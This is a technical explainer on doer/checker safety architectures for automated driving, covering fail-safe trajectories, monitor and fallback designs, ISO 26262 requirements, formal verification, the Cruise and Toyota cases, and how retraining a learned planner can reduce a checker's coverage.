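Step 2 predicts the whole region that another vehicle could occupy, whereas the checker in the car park assumed that everyone would keep a constant velocity. Suppose a vehicle ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can speed up or brake at 5 m/s², the limit that Pek and Althoff use. Speed limits aside, it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 m further along the road after one second, and between 10 and 30 m after two. The region grows so quickly that it soon blocks almost any path. A checker that required a clear road for the whole of the doer's plan would reject nearly every plan in city traffic. Step 3 avoids this by requiring only that the beginning of the plan is safe and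 that an escape follows it. In the next cycle, fresh measurements shrink the regions again, and the checker can usually approve a little more of the plan.

For step 3, the checker needs to know which states leave a way out. Pek and Althoff calculate two kinds. In the first, the car keeps enough distance to brake behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle makes an emergency stop. Their main formula for the distance is the RSS gap without the terms for acceleration during the response time. In the second kind, the car is too close to brake but can still swerve into an adjacent lane. The time this takes is

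t = √(2·d / a) + δ,

where d is the sideways distance to the other lane, a the highest sideways acceleration and δ the response time of the steering. With their values of 3.5 m, 8 m/s² and 0.3 s, swerving takes about 1.24 s. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) the car can therefore start to swerve 17 m before a stationary obstacle, whereas braking at 4 m/s² would take 28 m. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking takes less room. The checker tries braking first, as passengers tend to prefer it, and considers a swerve only if braking would not be enough and the other lane is free.

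The proof that the car stays safe is by induction. The car starts stationary, and remaining stationary counts as a fail-safe trajectory. In every later cycle, the car either receives a new path with a verified ending or still has the old one, so it never has to find an escape path in an emergency. The scheme also tolerates some failures of the checker. If the calculation in step 4 produces no answer, the car follows the safe path it already has and loses some comfort and time.

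#### The test drives

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series at speeds of up to 15 m/s. One was a practical but limited version of the malicious-doer test. They gave the BMW a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side, with a foam car standing in the lane. The planner accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the foam car. The checker let it drive for 7 s, then switched to the fail-safe trajectory, and the BMW stopped just short of the foam car.

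In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian with simulated movements and stopped in the next lane. Each verification in these three experiments took 13 to 26 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat many times a second. The car remained safe in all 127 drives, though the scenarios were fairly simple and always left it room to escape.

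The researchers used recorded drives to test the checker in denser traffic. A person drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route near Munich, and the researchers later ran the checker on the data, treating the person's driving as the doer's output. On the drive with the most interventions, the checker could not verify 101 of 6,157 attempts, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand and considered 47 of the rejections justified. In 26 of these, the driver was following too closely, and most of the others came from uncertain measurements. Of the 54 unjustified rejections, 33 arose because the checker did not account for right-of-way rules at junctions, 14 because the optimisation software failed to find a path that existed, and 7 because a vehicle had turned into a car park that was not on the map.

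The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30%. That is a modest disruption compared with the simple checkers that stop for snow. But these figures come from a human driver on one route. A planner trained on human driving may well follow other cars as closely as people do, and the checker would then keep interrupting it. The recordings also can't show how the traffic behind would have responded, because the car never carried out the interventions.

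The 2020 study by Pek, Manzinger and colleagues had the same limitation. According to the science news service Scimex, the researchers replayed real city traffic to the algorithm. The checker released only safe paths, even with a planner unaware of other road users. Pek's thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), reports further tests with learned planners and discusses an ASIL D version of the checker as one prospect.

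#### What the proof assumes

Legal safety concerns blame as well as harm, so if another driver breaks the rules and hits the car, the guarantee has not failed, although people may be hurt. The system can widen its prediction to allow for individual road users who are visibly misbehaving, but the guarantee can't cover every illegal movement, because a car that allowed for all of them could hardly move.

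Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. The checker can allow for an error in an object's position by enlarging the region around it, but it can't do this for an object the sensors have missed, so it could verify an unsafe path past an undetected cyclist.

If the computer that holds the stored path loses power, the path is lost too, so the car needs a copy in a second unit that can measure the car's motion and command the steering and brakes. Fail-safe trajectories work well when a working system produces a bad plan, but they must be combined with redundant hardware to handle a hardware failure.

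### Three channels and a decision

If a second planner is added and both are working but propose different paths, the two channels alone provide no way to choose between them. A third planner and a majority vote would not help much, because three good planners may well choose three different safe paths around a parked van, leaving no majority.

The usual solution gives the channels different jobs. Mobileye's version has a primary, a guardian and a fallback. The primary proposes an output, and the guardian checks whether it is valid without having to choose the best path itself. If the guardian rejects the output, the system uses the fallback's instead.

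TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, with a primary driving system, a monitor, a fallback and a decision system. In every cycle, the primary and the fallback each produce either paths or speed and steering commands, and the monitor checks both outputs. The decision system forwards the primary's output if the monitor approves it, and the fallback's output if the monitor finds the primary's unsafe. This selection requires no knowledge of traffic, so the decision system can be simple.

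Kopetz treats the primary, the monitor and the fallback each as a fault-containment unit, a part that may fail as a whole without causing the others to fail. If one chip in the primary's computer fails, he counts the entire primary as faulty and assumes that it may send anything. The decision system consists of two further units, which designers must restrict to milder kinds of failure. One way to do this is lock-step, where two processors run the same program and the unit stops sending output if their results differ.

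Assume that the decision system uses the fallback whenever it has no approval for the primary. Single failures then have the following effects:

| Failure | What the car does | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| The primary proposes an unsafe path | Follows the fallback | Its normal driving function |
| The monitor rejects everything | Follows the fallback and stops needlessly | Its normal driving function |
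| The monitor approves everything | Follows the primary as usual | All protection against an unsafe path |
| The fallback produces nonsense | Follows the primary as usual | Its means of stopping safely if the primary fails |
| One half of the decision system falls silent | Follows the output of the other half | Its spare decision unit |

No single failure in the table causes a crash, but the third and fourth don't affect how the car drives. In Kopetz's design, the monitor can detect a bad fallback because it checks the fallback's output even when the car isn't using it. The car can then end its trip while the primary still works. A monitor that approves everything is worse, because its messages look exactly like those of a healthy monitor supervising a good primary, and the car will follow the next unsafe path the primary produces.

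In the KTH design of Törngren and colleagues, the doer also monitors the supervisor. The supervisor sends it a regular live signal, and if the signal stops, the doer takes the car to a minimal risk condition. The car has no checker while it stops. Suppose the supervisor fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the doer notices at once, and the doer proposes one unsafe path an hour on average. If stopping takes 10 s, the chance of an unsafe path during the stop is about 1 in 360, so a supervisor failure followed by an unsafe path during the stop occurs at a rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the doer never notices the failure, it will probably carry out an unsafe path within an hour or two.

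The live signal is only a heartbeat, however, so Törngren and colleagues also require the supervisor to detect its own errors.

TTTech Auto reports that it explored every failure scenario in a model of Kopetz's architecture and found the architecture safe. The company sells such analyses and gives little detail about the model. The result is still plausible for the logic of failing units and messages, which is all it covers. It does not show whether the monitor's definition of unsafe is complete, or whether all three channels would miss the same pedestrian in fog. With a learned planner, unsafe paths also can't be treated as rare faults that occur without any other fault. If the primary proposes one every hour, any defect in the monitor will soon coincide with one.

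The designs differ on when the doer may resume control. Pek and Althoff return control as soon as the checker can verify a new path, which is reasonable when the only problem was one bad plan. In the delivery van, only the safety driver can release the emergency brake. Törngren and colleagues mention returning control to the doer as a possible extension. Automatic return seems unwise after a hardware fault, because a loose connector may work again for a few seconds, and control would then switch back and forth when the car most needs a steady course.

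### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. She was trapped underneath when it tried to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at about 7 mph (11 km/h) before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to NHTSA in November 2023. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, and was programmed to respond to side collisions by leaving the traffic lane rather than remaining stationary. The recall covered 950 vehicles and changed the software that detects collisions and chooses the response.

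Cruise also commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to one of the car's side cameras after the impact. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without finding out more.

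The car was responding to a collision, not to a rejection by a checker, but a fallback also has to choose between stopping in the lane and pulling over. Many designers would rank pulling over higher, and it is normally the better response because it takes the car out of traffic. In this case the car was already in the safer state when it stopped in the lane, and it left that state to pull over, which was intended to reduce risk. The manoeuvre was dangerous even without a steering or braking failure, because the car's model of the situation did not include the person underneath it.

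A separate checker working from the same information about the scene would probably have approved the pull-over. The way to the kerb may have been clear, and a collision test checks for objects the car might hit, not for someone already under it. A fail-safe trajectory would not have helped either, because its proof starts from a list of known obstacles. Kopetz's monitor checks both the primary's path and the fallback's, but it too can only compare each path with what its sensors detect.

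A more promising rule would treat a collision as evidence that the car's picture of its surroundings may be wrong. After any impact that could involve a person, the car would stay where it was until it had positive evidence that nobody was underneath or in contact with it. An empty list of tracked pedestrians would not count as such evidence. Under this rule, the car would sometimes block a lane after hitting a traffic cone. The rule would also need an exception for places such as railway crossings, where staying put could kill the people inside, and the car would have to recognize those places reliably.

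## What does high-integrity development of the checker involve?

When a checker rejects a path, a chain of equipment has to work for the car to slow down. Under the decomposition rules, every part of that chain inherits the checker's ASIL D.

### From the sensor to the brakes

*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) requires a supervisor to be simple and predictable enough for engineers to verify, and extends the integrity requirement to its hardware. For a car, the chain looks roughly like this:

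| Part | A fault that defeats the rejection |
|---|---|
| Sensors and their network | The checker receives the obstacle's position too late, or never |
| Checking software | It calculates too small a minimum gap |
| Processor and memory | A flipped bit changes a limit, or the check misses its deadline |
| Power supply | The checker shuts down while the doer keeps driving |
| Switch | The doer's commands still reach the brakes and steering |
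| Fallback, brakes and steering | The doer is cut off, but nothing stops the car safely |

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) assigns these parts to layers with different integrity levels. Monitors that run beside the driving software need only low integrity, and those that watch each main computer need medium integrity. A separate high-integrity safety controller has its own sensors and its own network to the brakes, and it controls the power supplies. Before it makes a safe stop, it switches off the computer that was driving the car, because a faulty computer might keep sending commands.

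Cutting the power is crude, but it works even if the faulty computer doesn't respond to commands. It also means that a fault in the safety controller could cause harm by switching off a healthy doer on a motorway. Fu and colleagues assume that the safety controller fails only by falling silent, and the controller's developers would have to justify that assumption.

If the checker's view of the world comes from the doer's own learned perception, the rating of the checking software is weak evidence of safety. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) proposes a small monitor that compares the list of detected objects with LiDAR data and tests whether each object's motion is physically plausible. In simulation, it caught more than 90% of position errors above 0.7 m, but it reliably caught lasting speed errors only above 6 m/s, twice the paper's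 threshold for a critical error. If the perception system constantly overestimates the speed of a car ahead by 5 m/s, the monitor may well miss the error, which shrinks the calculated minimum gap from 43 m to 29 m in the RSS example with a response time of 0.5 s. The monitor took about 30 ms on a processor the paper describes as ASIL-capable, but it was a prototype half written in Python, and running it on such a processor does not make it ASIL D software.

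### What ASIL D requires

For software, ISO 26262 lists development methods and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. At ASIL D, it highly recommends code inspections, static analysis, analysis of how data and control flow through the program, and fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a value and observe the result. Developers who leave out a highly recommended method need a good reason.

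More rigorous test coverage can catch mistakes that simpler tests miss. Suppose a checker rejects a path if the gap is below the minimum and the car is closing on the obstacle. One test where both conditions are true and one where both are false would exercise both outcomes of this rule, which testers call branch coverage. But both tests would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

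The standard highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage only at ASIL D. This coverage requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The tester now needs one case where only the gap is too small and another where only the closing condition is true, and code with the mistaken "or" fails both. A few hundred lines of conventional rules can be tested this way. The same testing would reveal very little about a neural network, because the network's code has few branches and a single image may run nearly all of it.

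ISO 26262 also requires a functional safety assessment. For ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department that developed the product in management, resources and release authority, but can work for the same company.

For random hardware faults, there are three numerical targets at ASIL D. Two of them are ratios:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults) / (rate of all faults) ≥ 99%

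latent-fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults) / (rate of all faults except single-point and residual ones) ≥ 90%

A single-point fault violates the safety goal by itself and occurs in a part that no safety mechanism covers. A residual fault also violates the safety goal by itself, but it occurs in a part that has a safety mechanism, which fails to control it. A latent fault does harm only in combination with another fault, and neither a safety mechanism nor the driver, if there is one, detects it in the meantime. The third target limits violations of the safety goal by random hardware failures to fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is the 10 FIT used earlier.

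If the safety-related hardware has a total fault rate of 1,000 FIT, at most 10 FIT may come from single-point and residual faults. Of the remaining 990 FIT, at most 99 may be latent.

### Latent faults and how to expose them

A broken doer is usually easy to notice because it drives the car all the time. A checker may have nothing to reject for hours, so one that approves everything, like the failed monitor in Kopetz's design, can go unnoticed for a long time.

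Suppose faults of this kind occur at 100 FIT, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly what the latent-fault metric allowed in the example. An unsafe path gets through if the doer proposes one after the fault and before the next test of the checker. If the doer proposes unsafe paths at a rate u and the tests are a time T apart, this happens at an average rate of

10⁻⁷ × [1 − (1 − e^(−uT)) / (uT)] per hour.

When uT is small, this is about 10⁻⁷ × uT / 2. The table assumes that a car drives for 8,000 hours in its life and that the tests find every such fault.

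| When the checker is tested | Doer unsafe once in 100,000 hours | Doer unsafe once an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Before every one-hour trip | 5 × 10⁻¹³ per hour | 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Ten times a second | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ per hour | 1 × 10⁻¹² per hour |

If the doer rarely goes wrong, even an untested checker stays below 10⁻⁸ per hour. If a learned planner proposes an unsafe path every hour, the rate is ten times too high without tests and still four times too high with a test before every trip. The hardware targets don't capture this problem because they cover only hardware faults, not a planner's bad proposals.

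A start-up test runs before the car moves. Circuits on the chip test the memory and logic. The checker can also be given a stored unsafe path, which it must reject, and the switch must then cut off the doer. Testing the switch is safe only while the car is stationary. A robotaxi that stays on for 20 hours would get one such test a day, which is hardly better than none for the planner that errs hourly. The operator could repeat the test whenever the car waits for a passenger.

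Challenge-response tests run while the car is driving. Another component sends the checker a question, and the checker must return the right answer within a time limit. Unlike a heartbeat, a correct answer requires the processor and memory to work. In the design by Fu and colleagues, the safety controller and the main vehicle controller test each other this way.

The test should exercise the collision check itself, for example with a stored path that hits an obstacle, and the switch must never treat that path as a real one. If the checker fails the test, the car has to stop without it, as in the KTH design. With the planner that errs once an hour, a ten-second stop adds a risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, far more than the delay between tests adds.

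### The dispute over Toyota's throttle

A safety mechanism can also fail together with the function it guards. This was the central allegation in the dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle, whose software used no machine learning. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a fatal 2007 crash involving a 2005 Camry. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle software, and Toyota blamed the driver.

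Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* presents the findings of the plaintiffs' software experts, who spent about 18 months with the source code. The main processor ran 24 tasks, programs that should all keep running. One of them, known at the trial as Task X, calculated the throttle command and contained all five of the fail-safe modes that were supposed to respond to faults. According to Barr, a single flipped bit could stop Task X, which would disable both the driver's control of the throttle and the fail-safes. A separate task would keep driving the throttle motor with the last command.

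The processor also had a watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor unless the software regularly resets the timer. Barr found that a timer interrupt did the resetting, the same flaw as in a typical heartbeat. In vehicle tests, 15 of the 24 tasks stopped running at least once without being detected.

Koopman, who testified for the plaintiffs against Toyota, argues in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that a fault containment region cannot reliably check itself. Toyota had a second region, a monitor chip with its own software. But both copies of the accelerator signal passed through one input block on that chip, so a fault there could give both processors a wrong signal.

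The monitor chip performed a "brake echo check". According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), if Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the chip was meant to detect a mismatch after about 200 ms, force the throttle to idle, and stall the engine about 3 s later. Barr and Koopman objected that the check required a change in the brake signal. A driver who was already braking when Task X died might have to lift their foot off the pedal completely, which few people would do in a runaway car. In one test, more than 30 seconds passed without any fail-safe acting.

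Toyota had not reviewed the monitor chip's software and did not receive its source code from the supplier. Barr proposed a simple rule under which the chip would reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. This rule would have made the chip a real checker, because it tests the output against what the driver wants, whatever caused the fault.

NASA had investigated the throttle in 2010 and 2011 and found no electronic cause of unintended acceleration. The US Transportation Secretary announced that there was no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration, but according to Koopman, NASA's report did not exonerate the system. Koopman also says that NASA did not analyse the monitor chip's software and credited the 2005 model's memory with error correction it did not have.

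The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages. Toyota continued to dispute that the system was flawed. Its expert had testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence.

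The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, whose author had not seen the source code, raises a strong objection to the experts' explanation. If the driver had already taken her foot off the accelerator, Task X would have set the throttle to idle before it stopped running, and the brakes would have stopped the car. According to testimony quoted in the article, the acceleration began on an exit ramp, after she had braked to leave the highway. Barr answered that one corruption of memory could both stop Task X and open the throttle, but this requires more to go wrong at once.

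The verdict therefore leaves the cause of the crash uncertain, but the criticism of the design is better supported. If the experts described the code correctly, the fail-safes would have stopped working whenever Task X stopped running, whether or not that happened in the Oklahoma crash.

### Formal verification

If each of 24 tasks can be alive or dead, there are 2²⁴ (more than 16 million) combinations, even without considering when each task dies. Testers can try only a small sample of them. Formal verification is not compulsory, even at ASIL D, but it can cover every case in a mathematical model, so it suits the parts of a checker that are mostly logic.

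#### The safe-stop supervisor

In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor for an Automated Vehicle* (2019), Krook, Svensson and colleagues verified software for a research car at KTH. The supervisor coordinates the car's planners and starts a safe-stop planner if satellite positioning or ordinary planning fails. If the safe-stop planner also fails, the supervisor applies the emergency brake. The supervisor is the switching part of a doer/checker pair, because it responds to reported failures and does not test paths for collisions.

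The team generated the supervisor's C++ code from a state diagram, then translated the diagram by hand into the language of SPIN, a model checker. SPIN proved all seven requirements in 247 seconds, and its largest search covered 127 million state transitions. The team also gave SPIN the false claim that the car never reaches its destination, and SPIN found a counterexample in 0.6 seconds. This was a sensible precaution because a car that can never move would satisfy many safety requirements. In a real drive with a simulated positioning failure, the car stopped beside the road.

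The proof assumes that the other components behave as modelled, for example that the emergency brake can always stop the car. The safe-stop planner may find no suitable path, in which case the car will probably stop in an active lane.

Developers can also make mistakes when writing the requirements. One requirement is that after a safe stop, an error must have occurred and the safe-stop planner must have succeeded. The published formula joins four kinds of error with "or", then adds the planner's success with "and", without brackets around the errors. "And" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", so the formula requires the planner's success only with the fourth kind of error. The missing brackets may be a printing mistake, but SPIN would have reported success for the weaker formula too.

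Krook, Kianfar and Fabian point out in a follow-up paper, *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle* (2020), that a proof becomes invalid if developers change the code without updating the model. They therefore tried generating the software automatically from a formal specification.

#### The commander and monitor

*Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević of TTTech and Mälardalen University, examines a doer/checker pair. The monitor calculates the free space around the car and approves a path only if it lies entirely inside that space. Because the monitor's perception is simpler than the doer's, it may draw a wider boundary around an obstacle and reject a safe path. To prevent this, the monitor sends its free space to the doer, which plans within the area that is free according to both.

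The proof uses k-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first k steps from every starting state, and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next. It establishes that the monitor never rejects a correct doer's safe path unless the monitor itself has failed. Building the model and proof took an expert less than a month, and each check ran in seconds on a laptop.

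The proof is about permissiveness, and Mehmed and colleagues leave out of scope the case where the monitor approves an unsafe path. They also assume that only one region fails at a time, that the final check fails silently, and that a working doer can always find a path inside the shared free space. The last assumption may not hold in a narrow street, where the monitor's wide margins could leave no path.

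#### Larger switching systems

Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, verified the logic that switches a vehicle control system between its normal mode and three fallback channels. One of them worked at BMW. Their model had about 1,500 lines, 38 requirements and 42 possible failure states. They checked every single failure and every ordered pair, which gave

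42 + 42 × 42 = 1,806 combinations.

A full search used too much time or memory, so Fritzsch and colleagues limited each run to 70 steps. The whole set then took about 30 hours on 40 processor cores. Each step represents 10 ms, so the runs covered only 0.7 s of operation, including 0.15 s for starting up. This may be long enough to test a switchover, but it would miss a fault that appears several seconds into a safe stop. The model also updates all control units at once, while real units exchange messages at slightly different times. The researchers acknowledge both limits.

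Fu and colleagues' layered design shows how such a limit can hide a fault. They modelled the design in 746 lines of mCRL2, another formal language. An early version met all its requirements when the network could hold one or two messages, but with room for three, a search of more than ten days found a deadlock. Diagnostic messages about a failed safety sensor had filled the network, so the main controller could not send the command that would take the car to a repair shop. The team added the missing transitions and verified a final model with over a billion states.

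That proof assumes that monitors detect every fault, that the power supply and the secondary network never fail, and that faults occur only in combinations that leave the vehicle some way to stop. The assumption about detection is the most generous, since it rules out latent faults.

#### Proofs that include the surroundings

Most of these models contain no other traffic, but *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) includes it in a proof about pulling over across several lanes. In the proof, the car reaches its stopping point on the shoulder without a collision, provided that all other vehicles keep a constant speed. Drivers tend to brake when they see a car moving across their lane, so a real pull-over would often break that assumption.

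*Safe-ROS* (2025) verifies a safety function that monitors an autonomous robot and intervenes when necessary. The proof uses the robot's "beliefs", which are statements about the world that software derives from sensor messages. It doesn't show that the sensor readings are valid or that the software translates them correctly. A vehicle whose checker has a verified rule for pedestrians could therefore still hit one if the software never derives the belief that a pedestrian is there.

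## How much risk does the pair remove, and does the figure survive retraining?

A checker built to ASIL D can still let unsafe paths through, because its rules or sensors may not recognise them. To claim a reduction in risk, developers need a figure for its coverage, the share of the doer's would-be accidents that the checker prevents. The usual calculation is

accident rate = rate of unsafe outputs × (1 − coverage).

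Suppose that a planner proposes one path per 1,000 hours that would cause an accident, and that the developers borrow the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour as their limit on accidents. Then

10⁻³ × (1 − coverage) ≤ 10⁻⁸, so 1 − coverage ≤ 10⁻⁵.

The checker may miss at most one unsafe path in 100,000.

### The test burden

If the checker misses each unsafe path with probability m, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that m is no higher than 10⁻⁵, testers need

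(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000.

The checker has to catch all 300,000 paths. If it misses one, the testers need about 470,000 in total. The paths must also be independent, so 300,000 slight variations on the same cut-in would count for little more than a single test.

Waiting for the planner to produce 300,000 unsafe paths on the road would take 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving. Directly demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ accidents per hour would take just as long, even if no accident occurred. Splitting the accident rate into two factors therefore shortens testing only if the testers can obtain unsafe paths faster than the planner produces them in traffic, for example by simulating difficult situations.

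Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a checker's coverage depends on the doer it monitors, so a figure measured with one version of the planner may not hold after retraining. They therefore call it illusory to measure coverage once, in extensive simulation, and then multiply that figure by the planner's new rate of unsafe outputs after each retraining. The method is tempting because measuring only the new rate takes far less testing.

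### Why coverage belongs to the pair

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, use the example of a program that calculates the sine of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Its checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1, or noticeably above the angle in radians. If a faulty version of the program sometimes returns 1.1, the checker catches every error, so its coverage is 1. If another faulty version sometimes returns 0.3 where the right answer is 0.9, the same checker catches none, so its coverage is 0.

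For any given situation and output, the checker either raises the alarm or does not. Coverage is the fraction of the doer's unsafe outputs that the checker flags, so it depends on how often the doer produces each one. Retraining the doer changes those frequencies and can in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1, even if the checker stays the same.

In an invented example, a car's checker catches 99% of the planner's errors around road users in plain view, but only 50% of those around partly hidden ones. All rates are per million hours.

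| | Old planner | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors around road users in plain view | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Errors around partly hidden road users | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| All unsafe outputs | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Coverage | 94% | 75% | 62% |
| Accidents with the checker | 5.9 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

Both releases make the planner five times safer on its own. A developer who kept using the old coverage would predict 1.2 accidents per million hours for either release. Release A has more than four times the predicted rate, and release B makes the car more dangerous than it was before retraining.

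Popov and Strigini point out that a change to the doer is certain to help only if it corrects some failures without introducing new ones. Release A meets this condition and release B does not. Developers who retrain a neural network cannot be sure of meeting it.

Even with an unchanged doer, testers can go wrong by averaging. Suppose that a car spends 90% of its time in clear weather, where the planner makes one error per 1,000 hours and the checker catches 99% of them. In fog, the planner makes ten errors per 1,000 hours and the checker catches 60%. Averaged over driving time, the planner makes 1.9 errors per 1,000 hours and the coverage is 95.1%, which suggests 0.093 accidents per 1,000 hours. The true figure is

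0.9 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.409,

more than four times as high, because the checker is weakest where the planner errs most. The difference between the two figures is a covariance, a measure of how error rate and coverage vary together across situations. Popov and Strigini stress that its sign is unknown in advance. A LiDAR checker may do well in darkness, where a camera-based planner struggles, and the same shortcut would then overstate the risk.

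These results also limit what testers can learn from fault injection. Popov and Strigini accept it for faults caused by cosmic rays, because exposing a computer to stronger radiation of the same kind makes faults more frequent but should leave the mix of faults much the same. They know of no comparable argument for design faults. A tester could easily distort 300,000 good paths at random, but many of the results would probably be wild swerves that any checker rejects, not smooth, plausible paths that pass too close to a cyclist.

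### A learned driver at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether retraining can undermine a checker in this way. Their doer was an end-to-end neural network that learned by trial and error to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They saved the network at five stages of its training, as controllers C1 to C5. Their checker used no machine learning and had its own LiDAR sensor. It compared consecutive scans to estimate the relative speed of objects ahead, and triggered emergency braking when the car got too close to an object to stop comfortably before reaching it.

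The trips started from 150 places in a simulated town. Each place had four levels of traffic: a default of 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, twice as many pedestrians, twice as many vehicles, and twice as many of both. Each combination had four random variations, so every controller drove the same 150 × 4 × 4 = 2,400 scenarios.

The researchers ran each scenario twice. In the first run, the controller drove without the checker until it crashed or reached its destination, and the researchers recorded its actions. In the second, they replayed those actions with the checker on, but let it brake only in the last 2 s before the recorded crash. They counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. If the checker had been able to brake at any time, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so much that it never met the hazard, and the researchers could not have tested how the checker handled it.

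The table compares C2 and C5, the two controllers that crashed least on their own. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 and checker | C5 and checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| More pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| More vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
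| More of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.192 | 0.220 |

C5 crashed less often than C2 at every level of traffic when each drove alone, but more often when both had the checker. The reversal was largest with more vehicles, where C5 crashed 26% less than C2 alone but 18% more with the checker. A developer who assumed that coverage had stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four levels for C5 with the checker. The observed average was 0.174, 63% higher.

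If the extra training had only removed some of C2's mistakes, the crash rate with the checker could not have risen. C5 must have more often made some kinds of mistakes that the checker handles badly, as in release B of the invented example.

Other stages of training had different effects. Between C1 and C2, the crash rate without the checker nearly halved in default traffic while coverage stayed at 0.76, so the rate with the checker fell by the same proportion. Between C4 and C5, the rate without the checker fell by 46%, but the rate with it fell by only 18%. A developer could not have predicted these effects from the controller's improvement alone.

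The paper gives no confidence intervals. Each controller ran 600 scenarios at each traffic level, so chance might explain the 4% difference between C2 and C5 with the checker in default traffic, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57.

#### How far the result carries over

All five controllers drove very badly. Even C5 crashed about every 3.4 km in default traffic without the checker, and a mature planner may make quite different mistakes. Terrosi and colleagues claim to have shown that the effect can occur, so nobody can assume in a safety argument that it is rare or impossible. They do not offer their figures as estimates for real cars. As future work, they propose repeated training with better drivers to find out how often the effect occurs. They also ask whether using the checker's alerts during training would make matters worse. It might well, since the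 network would learn to avoid precisely the mistakes that the checker can catch.

In the experiment, the checker also could not cause an accident, such as a rear-end collision after needless braking. With C5 in default traffic, the false alarm rate was 0.006. At ten simulation steps a second, this would mean a false alarm every 17 s on average, although several in a row may have had the same cause. Such a checker would be unusable on the road, and a less sensitive version would presumably prevent fewer crashes.

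*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three separate measures: the safety gained by adding the monitor, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost. Each is measured for a particular doer and monitor together.

The accident rate can be more sensitive to retraining when the checker is better. At a coverage of 0.57, losing the checker altogether would raise the accident rate by a factor of only 2.3. The planner at the start of this section needs a coverage of 0.99999, and if retraining reduced that to 0.999, the accident rate would rise a hundredfold. That drop in coverage would be hard to detect without a very large test.

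Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the doer and checker together after every change to the learned component. This takes a lot of testing. If the planner makes one error per 1,000 hours, 10,000 simulated cars running in real time would take 3.4 years to collect 300,000 errors, and the planner would be long out of date by then. Testers can speed this up by concentrating on difficult scenarios, but they need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road to turn the result into an accident rate.

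#### Work since 2022

There seems to be no published replication with a better-trained driver. The closest later work concerns other kinds of change. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, consider a vehicle that changes while its checker stays the same. The checker adjusts the learned controller's commands so that the distance to each obstacle stays at or above the braking distance

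m·v² / (2·F),

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. If a heavy load adds 20% to the mass, the braking distance also grows by 20%, and a checker that uses the old mass accepts gaps that are too small. Stolz and colleagues link the checker to the engineering models of the vehicle, so that a change in those models updates the checker automatically. In simulations of a simple vehicle among ten circular obstacles, this kept the safety guarantees intact.

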